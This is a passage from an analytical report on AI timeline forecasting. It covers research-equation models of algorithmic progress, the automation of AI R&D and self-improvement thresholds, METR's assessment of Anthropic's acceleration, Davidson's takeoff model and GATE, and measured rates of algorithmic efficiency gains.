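| 25% | 1.33× | 1.07× | 1.10× |
| 50% | 2× | 1.19× | 1.26× |
| 90% | 10× | 1.8× | 2.2× |
| 99% | 100× | 3.2× | 4.6× |

A λ below 1 reduces these figures further. With λ = 0.5 and a = 0.25, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only 1.8 times as fast.

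A constant uplift also gives S a head start rather than permanently faster growth, for the same reason that a single doubling of research input does. To keep speeding up progress, AI has to keep taking over more of the work or keep getting better at the work it already does.

### How the remaining tasks hold up research

The formula for u assumes that extra output on one task never makes up for a shortage on another. Benjamin Jones relaxes this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). (He is a different economist from Charles Jones, whose work underlies the research equation.) In his model, the speed-up depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how easily output on one task can replace output on another.

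For most of his examples, he sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. If AI becomes unlimitedly productive at everything it does, progress then speeds up by at most:

limit = 1 ÷ h²

Here h is the share of the original research budget spent on work AI still can't do. One factor of 1/h comes from moving money and people to that work, as in the formula for u. The second comes from AI's abundant output, which partly makes up for the scarcity of that work.

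Benjamin Jones starts with a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines and two-thirds on people. If the machines became infinitely productive but took over no human tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If they also took over a quarter of the human tasks, it would be 4 times as fast, and at 90% it would be 225 times as fast. However capable AI is, a tenfold speed-up is impossible until it takes over about half of the human tasks. Beyond that point, the productivity needed for a tenfold speed-up falls sharply as AI takes over more tasks. Machines would have to become about 100 times as productive if people kept 40% of their tasks, but only about ten times as productive if people kept 20%.

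An elasticity of 0.5 has some empirical support. Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and got a median close to that value, although they used differences between people in research teams, not between machines. Benjamin Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a regression calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet his own field, economics, has not advanced at anything like that rate.

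He counts software design among the fields where thinking makes up nearly all of the work, and where a very capable AI could therefore multiply progress enormously. AI research only partly fits this description, because it also needs experiments. If experiments take two-thirds of the research budget, as Ho and Whitfill guessed, and the elasticity between labour and experiments is 0.5, unlimited AI labour would make research at most 2.25 times as fast. This assumes that developers spend the salaries they save on more experiments. If experiment compute is fixed, the limit is 1.5 times. The evidence on how easily labour can replace experiments is too weak to confirm or exclude limits this low.

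### When AI does all of the research

Now suppose that AI can do everything researchers do and that developers' hardware stays fixed. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. If running costs fall as fast as training costs, AI labour is proportional to S. Start with research that needs only labour, so that R is proportional to S as well. The growth-rate formula becomes:

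growth rate of S = constant × S^λ × S^(−β) = constant × S^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates with no outside help if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r > 1. Each doubling of S doubles the research labour, which eventually yields r further doublings of S. Each round therefore brings more progress than the last if r is above 1, and less if r is below 1, in which case growth slows.

With a fixed stock of experiment compute, only the labour part of research input grows. Under Cobb-Douglas, the exponent changes to λ × a − β, and growth accelerates only if:

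r > 1 ÷ a

If labour's share is a third, r has to exceed 3. The estimate of 0.96 based on OpenAI's growth is far below that, and of the other software fields, only solvers for logical formulas had a central estimate above 3. Davidson and Houlden state their condition as r > 1 because their r already includes labour's share. Their median of 1.2 is above that threshold, and they put the probability of acceleration at about 60%.

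The bar would fall back to 1 if better algorithms also reduced the computation needed for each experiment in proportion to S. This may be true of experiments on small models, but it is less likely for experiments on methods whose benefits appear only near the scale of the largest training runs.

The same equation shows how quickly progress speeds up or slows down:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β − λ × a)

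Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes three months and β is 0.5. The table compares a loop that accelerates, one exactly at the threshold, and one with the returns implied by OpenAI's growth.

| Returns to labour alone (a × r) | Length of tenth doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain in S |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.6 months | 22 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.32 | 25 months | 9 years |

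Even the fading loop would complete three doublings in the first year, compared with one every 1.7 years in the earlier example of steady progress. So a forecaster who is confident that growth would fade still can't rule out very rapid progress in the first year.

In the accelerating case, S would become infinite after about 45 months, which is impossible. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by lowering r as software approaches a maximum efficiency, which they guess is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above its level at full automation. They start from AI that can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. With labour's share at a third, this 900-fold increase in labour would make research 9.7 times as fast, close to their median initial speed-up of 8. In their simulations, software improvements alone have about a 60% chance of producing more than three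 years' worth of recent AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten years' worth. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

Other limits could end the acceleration earlier. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight other economists consider a training method with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. As that part becomes cheaper, the other comes to account for nearly all of the cost, and further work by AI achieves little. Some kinds of efficiency also have low limits. If the basic routines that run on a chip already use half its capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient. Fixed hardware would also rule out gains that appear only in larger training runs.

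### A large share of the work, a small uplift

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI system, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. If the figure meant that Claude had taken over 26% of researchers' hours at no cost, labour uplift would be 1.35. With labour's share between a quarter and a third, research would be only 8% to 11% faster.

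The real effect could be smaller, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and some of it may be work that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose researchers complete 100 tasks, and AI then adds 35 minor ones that were not worth a person's time. AI now does 26% of all tasks but has saved the researchers no time. The same problem affects counts of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

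The effect could also be larger, because counting only the work Claude leads leaves out its help with everything else. Measuring the pace of progress directly avoids both problems. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released the same month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That lower bound is less than a doubling but well above what the 26% share alone would suggest.

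### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The data covered unreleased models as well as public ones.

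METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

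The acceleration in the index includes gains from larger training runs, so it understates the change in software progress. If half of the earlier progress came from software, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and the contribution of training compute hasn't changed, then with the old total pace set to 1, compute still contributes 0.5 and software contributes 1.4, up from 0.5. AI assistance accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without it, software would contribute 0.68, so AI research uplift is about 2.1 (1.4 / 0.68).

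Staff reports give a similar figure. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. If labour's share is between a quarter and a third, a twelvefold labour uplift makes research 1.9 to 2.3 times as fast. The agreement is encouraging, but both calculations depend on a guess, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. A 2025 study, for instance, found that AI slowed down experienced programmers. By the formula for u, a twelvefold uplift would also mean that AI was doing 92% of the work, far more than the 26% that Claude leads.

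The estimate of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. At 1.4, AI research uplift would be about 1.6. The benchmarks also mostly consist of well-defined tasks with clear answers. A forecast of transformative AI needs to cover less clear-cut work too, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could speed up progress on well-defined tasks, which include optimising algorithms, without doing the same for less clear-cut ones.

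Outsiders can't check much of the analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

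Other critics point to growth in compute. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing faster than its capabilities. METR's finding about training compute does not fully answer this, because companies have also been buying compute for experiments, and in the research equation more experiment compute raises S even if AI does none of the work. Estimating how much of the acceleration is due to AI therefore relies more on METR's judgement than estimating the acceleration itself.

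Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The company said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it might meet that threshold imminently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed a separate early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

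### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

AI can make research twice as fast without starting a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if developers add no more people or compute. That depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three responses:

r × (rise in research input per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of log S) > 1

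This is a more general version of the condition for full automation. It doesn't require AI labour to be proportional to S, so it also applies while people still do much of the work.

They set r to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They estimate from Epoch AI's data on models and their training compute that doubling S adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research input, or raises it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

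To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. They assume AI gave researchers no uplift then and a fourfold uplift by 2026, the average Anthropic staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

The true figure is probably lower still, because the fourfold uplift is self-reported and applies to people's own tasks rather than to research as a whole. If labour makes up a third of research input, a fourfold labour uplift raises research input only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. The loop would then have to be about five times as strong to sustain itself. In September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam similarly concluded from the available data, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, that the loop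 would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger.

Spending gives another estimate of how much AI researchers contribute, since a company that spends its research budget efficiently will spend a share on running them that reflects their contribution. Cunningham and colleagues cite work implying that one ECI point is equivalent to 15% to 30% more AI labour. For each point to raise research input by 15%, AI labour would have to make up at least half of the research budget. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher using about $600 of coding agents a day in late August 2026, or about $150,000 over a working year. If that researcher cost $1 million a year and their experiments cost $2 million, AI labour would make up about 5% of the budget. But the daily figure was about $150 in June, so companies may still be adjusting and the share could soon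 be much larger.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. A METR research note (2026) quotes two of the paper's authors calling their calibration very loose. The calibration assumes that S grows threefold per year, but the paper also lists a tenfold estimate, which covers gains beyond the first stage of training. Using that estimate would put r at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, which the 9% estimate would exceed but the 3% estimate would not.

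The loop also appears to be getting stronger. Part of Naam's argument, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, was that AI progress was not visibly accelerating, but METR has since reported an acceleration. His other arguments still apply. In OpenAI's data, AI automated only short pieces of research, and research effort has diminishing returns. Even METR concludes that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

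Anthropic employees estimated that Claude Mythos 5 made them about 6 times as productive and, within a few months, that a newer internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If labour's share is a third, that doubling raised research input by 26%. This would meet the threshold of 15% per point only if the newer model were no more than 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. The gap was probably larger, because Anthropic's models gained about a point a month between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 and have improved faster since. If the gap were five points, research input would have risen by a little under 5% per point, up from about 3% but only a third of the threshold.

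The Indian Express reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress, although Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. If AI takes over more of the remaining tasks, the contribution of each point could rise quickly, because the last tasks produce the largest gains in the formula for u. That contribution could fall if experiments become the main constraint.

A loop below the threshold still affects timelines because it amplifies the effect of the people and compute that developers add. Let q be the product of the three responses, so that the loop sustains itself when q exceeds 1. If q is constant and below 1, the loop multiplies the long-run effect of extra outside inputs on the growth of S by 1 ÷ (1 − q). Suppose outside inputs alone would halve the computation needed for a given capability every 1.7 years. The halving time would eventually shorten to about 1.4 years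 at a q of 0.2, roughly the value implied by 3% per point, and to about 10 months at a q of 0.5.

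## How did the first input-driven successors change the predicted date?

Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model has a median date of 2043, ten years earlier than the date he gives for Cotra's model. He kept her method for estimating how much computation the milestone would take with 2020 algorithms. He made two main changes, replacing her steady trends with research equations and letting AI systems do part of the research. The second change mattered much more. With human researchers alone, the software equation gives almost the same pace as a fixed trend.

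In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson also forecasts a harder milestone, the point when AI could "readily automate" all cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that replacing people would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run all the copies needed, whereas his definition of AGI requires only enough to run one copy. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. He assumes AGI takes ten times as much training computation as transformative AI.

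### One step of the model

The model runs forward in small steps of time. Each step starts with the largest training run:

effective compute = S × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Suppose a developer spends $100 billion on a training run, a dollar buys 10¹⁹ FLOP, and software is 100 times as efficient as in 2020. The run then has 10³² FLOP of effective compute.

That figure determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do. On Davidson's central settings, 10³² FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ FLOP is enough for all of them. He calls this 10,000-fold difference the effective FLOP gap. The model interpolates the requirements for other percentages. It also checks whether there is enough computing power to run the AI systems in place of people, and there usually is.

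AI then takes over its share of the research tasks, and people move to the tasks that remain. If AI does a fraction x of the tasks, research input rises by a factor between:

1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)³

Automating 20% of tasks raises research input by a factor of 1.25 to 1.95, and automating 50% raises it by a factor of 2 to 8. The lower figure in each range is the labour uplift from the previous section. The upper figure is the lower one cubed, and assumes unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks. The power of 3 comes from setting ρ at −0.5, a weaker bottleneck than in Benjamin Jones's examples, where the power is 2. Davidson also reserves some research tasks for equipment, or for experiment compute in software research, and neither people nor AI can do these.

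The research equations then turn this input into progress. Davidson fitted them to past data and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings of S, while each doubling for hardware research yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar.

Finally, AI raises economic output as well as research, and a larger economy spends more on training AI. If AI raises GDP growth from 3% to 7% a year, for example, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster. The next step therefore starts with better algorithms, cheaper computation and more money, so AI can do more tasks.

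Davidson set the schedule for human spending by judgement. He assumes that once AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year, investors and governments "wake up" to its value. The human labour in software research then grows 25% a year instead of 20%, and the human labour and equipment in hardware research grow 17% instead of 4%. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run also rises rapidly until it reaches a cap.

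### Which date did the model give?

Different accounts give different dates for Davidson's model because they describe different calculations.

| Date | What it measures | Davidson's figure for Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| 2043 | Median of 10,000 simulations with varying parameters | 2053 |
| 2044 | One run with best-guess parameters | 2050 |
| About 2039 | The best-guess run, with AI allowed to trade training for longer thinking | None given |

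The 2043 figure is the best one to compare with Cotra's median because the simulations draw the training requirement from her distribution (raised tenfold for the harder milestone). Davidson gives Cotra's median as 2053, a year later than the 2052 in her own report. The comparison of 2044 with 2050 instead uses a single requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP in both models.

*Takeoff speeds update* reruns the model with newer data and gives the model's original prediction as around 2040, which is probably from the best-guess run with the trade-off switched on. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports another median, 2045, from a different set of simulations.

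The ten-year shift is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast. Davidson's simulations give a 10% chance of full automation by about 2030 and an 80% chance by 2070. When he replaced Cotra's distribution of compute requirements with one whose median is about 10³¹ FLOP, five orders of magnitude lower, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034. That change moved the date about as much as all his changes to the structure of her model.

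The new structure did reduce the effect of a high requirement, as his single runs show.

| Requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap | Cotra's model | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 1,000× | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 10,000× | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 1,000,000× | 2062 | 2050 |

Between the first and last rows, Cotra's date moves by 19 years and Davidson's by 12. AI that falls far short of doing everything can already speed up research, so the last few orders of magnitude take less time than they would under a steady trend. The dates in the two columns also refer to different milestones, and Davidson notes that comparing the same milestone would show a larger shift.

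### How much came from spending and how much from AI labour?

Davidson attributes about six years of the shift to AI systems that speed up software research, hardware research and economic growth, and about two years to faster growth in spending on the largest training run. Cotra projects that this spending slows to 3% growth a year once a run costs about $200 billion, while Davidson projects that it keeps doubling about every three years until a run costs 1% of world GDP. The two effects total about eight years, more than the six-year difference between 2050 and 2044, because other parts of his model delay the date and his milestone is harder to reach.

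Growth in human research on software is separate from these causes and has only a small effect on the predicted date. After wake-up, cumulative spending on software research grows about 25% a year, so S grows 1.25 × 25% = 31% a year (continuously compounded) and doubles every 2.2 years. Davidson started from a doubling time of 2.5 years, which he chose to match Cotra's caution about how far measured progress would carry over to AGI. Over 20 years, the faster rate gives about one extra doubling. Once the share of chips used for the largest run has reached its cap, human investment raises effective compute by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so an extra doubling saves about nine months.

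The choice of starting rate mattered more. Most measurements Davidson considered showed software efficiency doubling every one to two years, and he estimates that a more aggressive starting rate would have moved the predicted arrival of AGI two to five years earlier. The upper end of that range is nearly as large as the effect of AI labour.

The simulations show how late the two models part. The table gives the median doubling time for each quantity, in years.

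| Time before full automation | Software efficiency | FLOP per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21 |
| 5 years | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In Davidson's model, software improves at close to the rate of a fixed trend with a 2.5-year halving time until about five years before full automation. Before then, a forecaster who watched only software efficiency would have little reason to prefer the model to the fixed trend. World output gives an earlier signal, but Davidson thinks the model exaggerates output growth because it leaves out the time businesses need to adopt AI.

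### Why automation shortens the last stretch 2.5-fold

In Davidson's best-guess run, AI takes about five years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Without help from AI, this takes about 12 years. He describes the effect as a 2.5-fold reduction, and a simple calculation gives the same figure.

Let x be the share of tasks that AI still cannot do, and suppose that x would fall at a constant speed of 1 without AI labour. Going from x = 0.8 to x = 0 then takes 0.8 units of time. If AI labour raises the speed to 1 ÷ x, which is the formula for labour uplift, the time becomes:

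∫ x dx from 0 to 0.8 = 0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32

The speed-up is a factor of 2.5 (0.8 divided by 0.32). It applies only to this passage, so dividing the whole wait since 2020 by 2.5 would be wrong.

The calculation also assumes that progress speeds up in full proportion to labour. If labour instead makes up a third of research input, as Ho and Whitfill's guess about spending implies, the speed becomes 1 ÷ x^(1/3) and the passage shortens only 1.4-fold. This takes λ as 1 and assumes that AI doesn't affect experiment compute. It also leaves out effects in Davidson's full model that push the other way, including very abundant AI labour and rising investment. Still, the comparison shows how much the 2.5-fold figure depends on the assumption that research is mostly cognitive work.

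AI could also reach full automation sooner by thinking for longer. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved performance as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. On his assumptions, by the time developers could afford a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP, they could run about 10 trillion copies of the resulting AI, so they might instead train a smaller model and give it far more time to think. He estimates that this could cut the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and that it brings the best-guess date forward by about five years.

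### Is the gap between 20% and 100% really 10,000-fold?

Davidson acknowledges that his evidence for the size of the gap is weak. Comparisons of human brain size and IQ suggest about two orders of magnitude. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he thought two more jumps of that size might be enough, so he guessed about five orders of magnitude from that comparison. He chose four as a central value and considered anything from one to eight plausible.

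An outside reviewer of a draft objected to this evidence in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. Some of it concerned how quickly AI passes through the human range at a single task, such as Go, but the gap in the model is between tasks that are easy for AI and tasks that are hard for it, and that gap could be much larger. The reviewer also argued that several of the estimates were lower bounds, so Davidson should have relied on the highest instead of averaging them.

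The published report includes evidence that AI was likely to solve some language benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less training computation than others. Davidson agreed that tasks across the economy would vary more, but his central estimate is still four orders of magnitude, so he only partly answers the objection.

A wider gap would make Davidson's date earlier if the requirement for AGI stayed the same, because AI could do 20% of tasks with less computation and would start helping with research sooner. When Davidson narrowed the gap so that going from 20% to 100% of tasks took two years less, full automation came about three years later.

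That result assumes that only the gap changes, but in practice several things could change together. For example, if the hardest tasks are very difficult for AI, its abundant work on easy tasks may also do less to make up for the shortage of human labour. Widening the gap to 10⁷, strengthening the bottleneck by moving ρ from −0.5 to −1.25 and removing the option of longer thinking makes full automation come later in the model, even with the requirement for AGI still at 10³⁶ FLOP. Davidson's rule that a slower passage means an earlier arrival is therefore a property of the model, and would hold in reality only if the causes of a slow passage didn't also delay progress in other ways.

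Another problem with the interpolation is that raising the computation required for the hardest tasks can lower it for the easiest. The model's code sets the threshold for automating 5% of tasks at the AGI requirement divided by the gap raised to the power 9.5/7. With a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and a gap of 10⁴, that threshold is about 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much computation, but still thinks 10³² FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks. The requirement becomes 10³⁹ FLOP, the gap becomes 10⁷, and the 5% threshold falls to 10²⁹·⁵ FLOP, about a twelfth of its previous value. Wake-up and the extra investment that follows it then come about two and a half years sooner.

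Davidson's partial defence is that if tasks lie close together above 20%, they probably lie close together below it too. This may be right on average, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has learned something only about the hardest tasks.

### What else the model leaves out

The reviewer also questioned the formula for effective compute, in which a better algorithm multiplies physical compute by the same factor at every scale. In scaling experiments by Droppo and Elibol, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with training compute raised to the power 0.18. If a future design had a similar advantage over current ones, its benefit would grow about 150-fold between runs of 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP. That equals more than five years of progress at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Gundlach and colleagues later found a similar pattern, but nobody knows whether it will hold for future designs.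 Davidson's published model still uses the simple formula.

Davidson did respond to other points from the reviewer. He had switched off the option of longer thinking in the draft, and the reviewer thought the case for including it was strong. In the published report, he lists it among the reasons his median is earlier than Cotra's.

Another objection was that the model ignores delays in putting AI to use. If each advance takes some minimum time to adopt, software progress can't accelerate without limit, because every round of improvement has to wait for the last. Davidson agrees that the model leaves out these delays and accepts that including them would make AGI arrive later. He expects them to be short in AI research, where developers face fewer regulations and don't have to win over customers. His own estimates allow for a transition to full automation about 30% slower than in the simulations.

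The reviewer expected an earlier date mainly because a new technique might suddenly make AI much more capable. For instance, the reviewer thought that asking a language model to reason step by step was a change in kind that would not show up in any measure of training efficiency. Davidson's equations produce only continuous progress. He put the probability of a large jump around the human level at about 6%, and in his personal forecast he manually added about ten percentage points to the chance of a passage lasting less than a year.

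None of this tests whether the model can predict anything. The reviewer suggested starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with the next decade of AI progress, but admitted that Davidson had probably already fitted some parameters to that decade. Such a test could check the equations for human research, but it would provide little evidence about AI labour, which contributed almost nothing before 2022. AI labour therefore has the least historical evidence of any part of the model, even though it moved the date most.

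### GATE and the choice of how much to invest

Davidson listed as a limitation that he did not model why anyone would pay for larger training runs or more research, and he called his assumptions about spending before and after wake-up "hacky". Epoch AI addressed this in 2025 with *GATE*, which calculates investment from the benefits it brings. According to AI Futures Project, both models estimate the training requirement as Cotra did and also model the automation of AI research.

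In *GATE*, an imaginary planner divides the whole economy's output between consumption and investment, including investment in AI. The planner maximizes the total value of consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. If AI will soon be able to do more tasks, investing now becomes more attractive, so spending rises without any wake-up date.

This can produce very rapid growth because, as the economist Ben Golub notes in his review of the paper, AI turns labour into something an economy can accumulate, as it already does with machines. A country can't quickly double its workforce, but with suitable AI it could build more data centres and run more "digital workers". The costs of expanding quickly and the tasks that AI cannot yet do slow this growth.

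The default results are hard to believe. As soon as the simulation starts, the planner devotes about 20% of world output to investment in AI, which Epoch AI itself calls unrealistic in *Announcing GATE*. The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* points out that world GDP also grows by 23% in 2027 by default, compared with a recent rate of about 3%. The likely reason is that the planner, unlike real investors, knows in advance how much computation full automation will take and how much it will be worth.

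Epoch AI's optional extensions account for this uncertainty, for companies' underinvestment in research, and for workers who cannot easily move to new tasks. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth is slower with all three switched on. World output still grows 12% a year by the time AI has automated 40% of tasks, and growth becomes explosive around full automation.

In the default simulation, the economic gains build up over roughly a decade as AI automates more tasks. Counting from the model's release in March 2025, that suggests a date in the mid-2030s, somewhat earlier than Davidson's median. But the simulated economy starts with a level of AI investment that the real one has never had, so the result is better evidence of how strongly investment could accelerate automation than of when automation will happen. In its documentation, Epoch AI recommends the model for general patterns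 and describes its numerical predictions as much less reliable. Its *Epoch impact report 2025* lists calibration against real-world data as work still to do.

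## Was the 2020 forecast wrong because of the form or because of the number?

The error was mostly in the number. Cotra's median date of 2052 is still decades away, so nobody can yet say whether the forecast itself was wrong, but six years of evidence bear on her assumptions. She assumed slower algorithmic progress than researchers have since measured, even for the years before her report. In 2023, Davidson replaced her fixed trend with research equations but still made nearly the same mistake, because he started from a similar rate.

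Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares the forecasts with measured growth in his 2026 review. Cotra and Davidson put software efficiency growth at about 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI measured 3.0-fold. They came closer on physical compute, which grew 3.6-fold a year, compared with the 2.8-fold their figures imply. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold implied by their forecasts. The 1.3 is approximate for both models, since Davidson's starting rate was 1.32 and Cotra's halving times give 1.22 to 1.41, with more than half of the weight at 1.41.

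### How fast have algorithms improved?

Ho and colleagues published the first estimate for language models in 2024, a halving time of 8 months. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from its size, its training data and its year. The estimate covers only pre-training, when a model learns from a large body of text, and leaves out later refinements such as training it to reason step by step.

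Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, because most individual benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. They then assumed:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k). For the most capable models, Δb was 0.297. The average k was 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. These values give a gain of about 6-fold a year. But k is in the exponent, so small errors in it change the estimated gain a lot. The three families individually give gains of 4-, 5- and 20-fold a year.

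MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, by tracking the smallest training run that had reached each capability level by a given date. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average. Matching a capability can be much easier than reaching it first, since a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Cotra's forecast concerns the first transformative model, so neither figure should be used in her formula.

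Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* added that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. Reasoning models also save training computation partly by using more computation each time they run. Critics suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the result, but removing them only lowered the average from about 60-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold.

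Anson Ho, first author on both papers above, reviewed all these estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter. His best guess for all stages of training is about 10-fold a year, and he suspects that better data accounts for much of that gain.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× | 8 months |
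| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Most capable models | 6× | 1–50× | 4.6 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Models with the best algorithms of their time | 9× | 3–40× | 3.8 months |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 3.6 months |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–30,000× between capability levels | 2 to 3 months |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a more cautious range of 2- to 6-fold a year from a 2024 study. A rate of 3-fold is therefore a conservative correction to Cotra's figure.

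### Was progress already faster before 2020?

If progress had matched Cotra's assumption until 2020 and then sped up, the forecast would have been wrong because it assumed a fixed trend. The 2024 estimate can't test this directly, because Ho and colleagues fitted one constant rate to the whole period, but a rough calculation suggests that a speedup after 2020 is unlikely. At one halving every 8 months, the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 contain 16.5 halvings. Cotra's fastest rate gives only four by 2020, so the other 12.5 would have had to happen in three years, or about one every three months. At the slow end of the estimate's interval, one halving every 14 months, the rate after 2020 would be about one every six or seven months, so the data don't rule out a speedup.

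Image recognition, the source of Cotra's main measurement, also seems to have progressed faster than she thought. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a later estimate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for computer vision, or a halving every nine months. The model still adjusts for how well that progress carries over to transformative AI, which was Cotra's reason for caution.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why the AlexNet comparison gave a halving time as long as 16 months. The comparison's result depends on the accuracy researchers choose as the target. An old model can reach an easy target with a somewhat larger training run, so better algorithms appear to save little compute, but it might need an enormous run to reach a hard one. AlexNet's 2012 accuracy was an easy target by 2019.

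The rate of progress also depends on the size of the models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20. That is about 1.35-fold a year, almost exactly the rate Alexander gives for Cotra. According to Epoch AI, the same experiments imply 2.23-fold a year at around 10²³ FLOP.

The AlexNet measurement corresponds to 0.75 doublings of software efficiency a year, which Cotra lowered to about 0.38. Epoch AI's 3-fold annual rate is 1.58 doublings. Cotra's adjustment accounts for roughly 30% of her shortfall from Epoch AI's rate, and the measurement she started from accounts for the rest.

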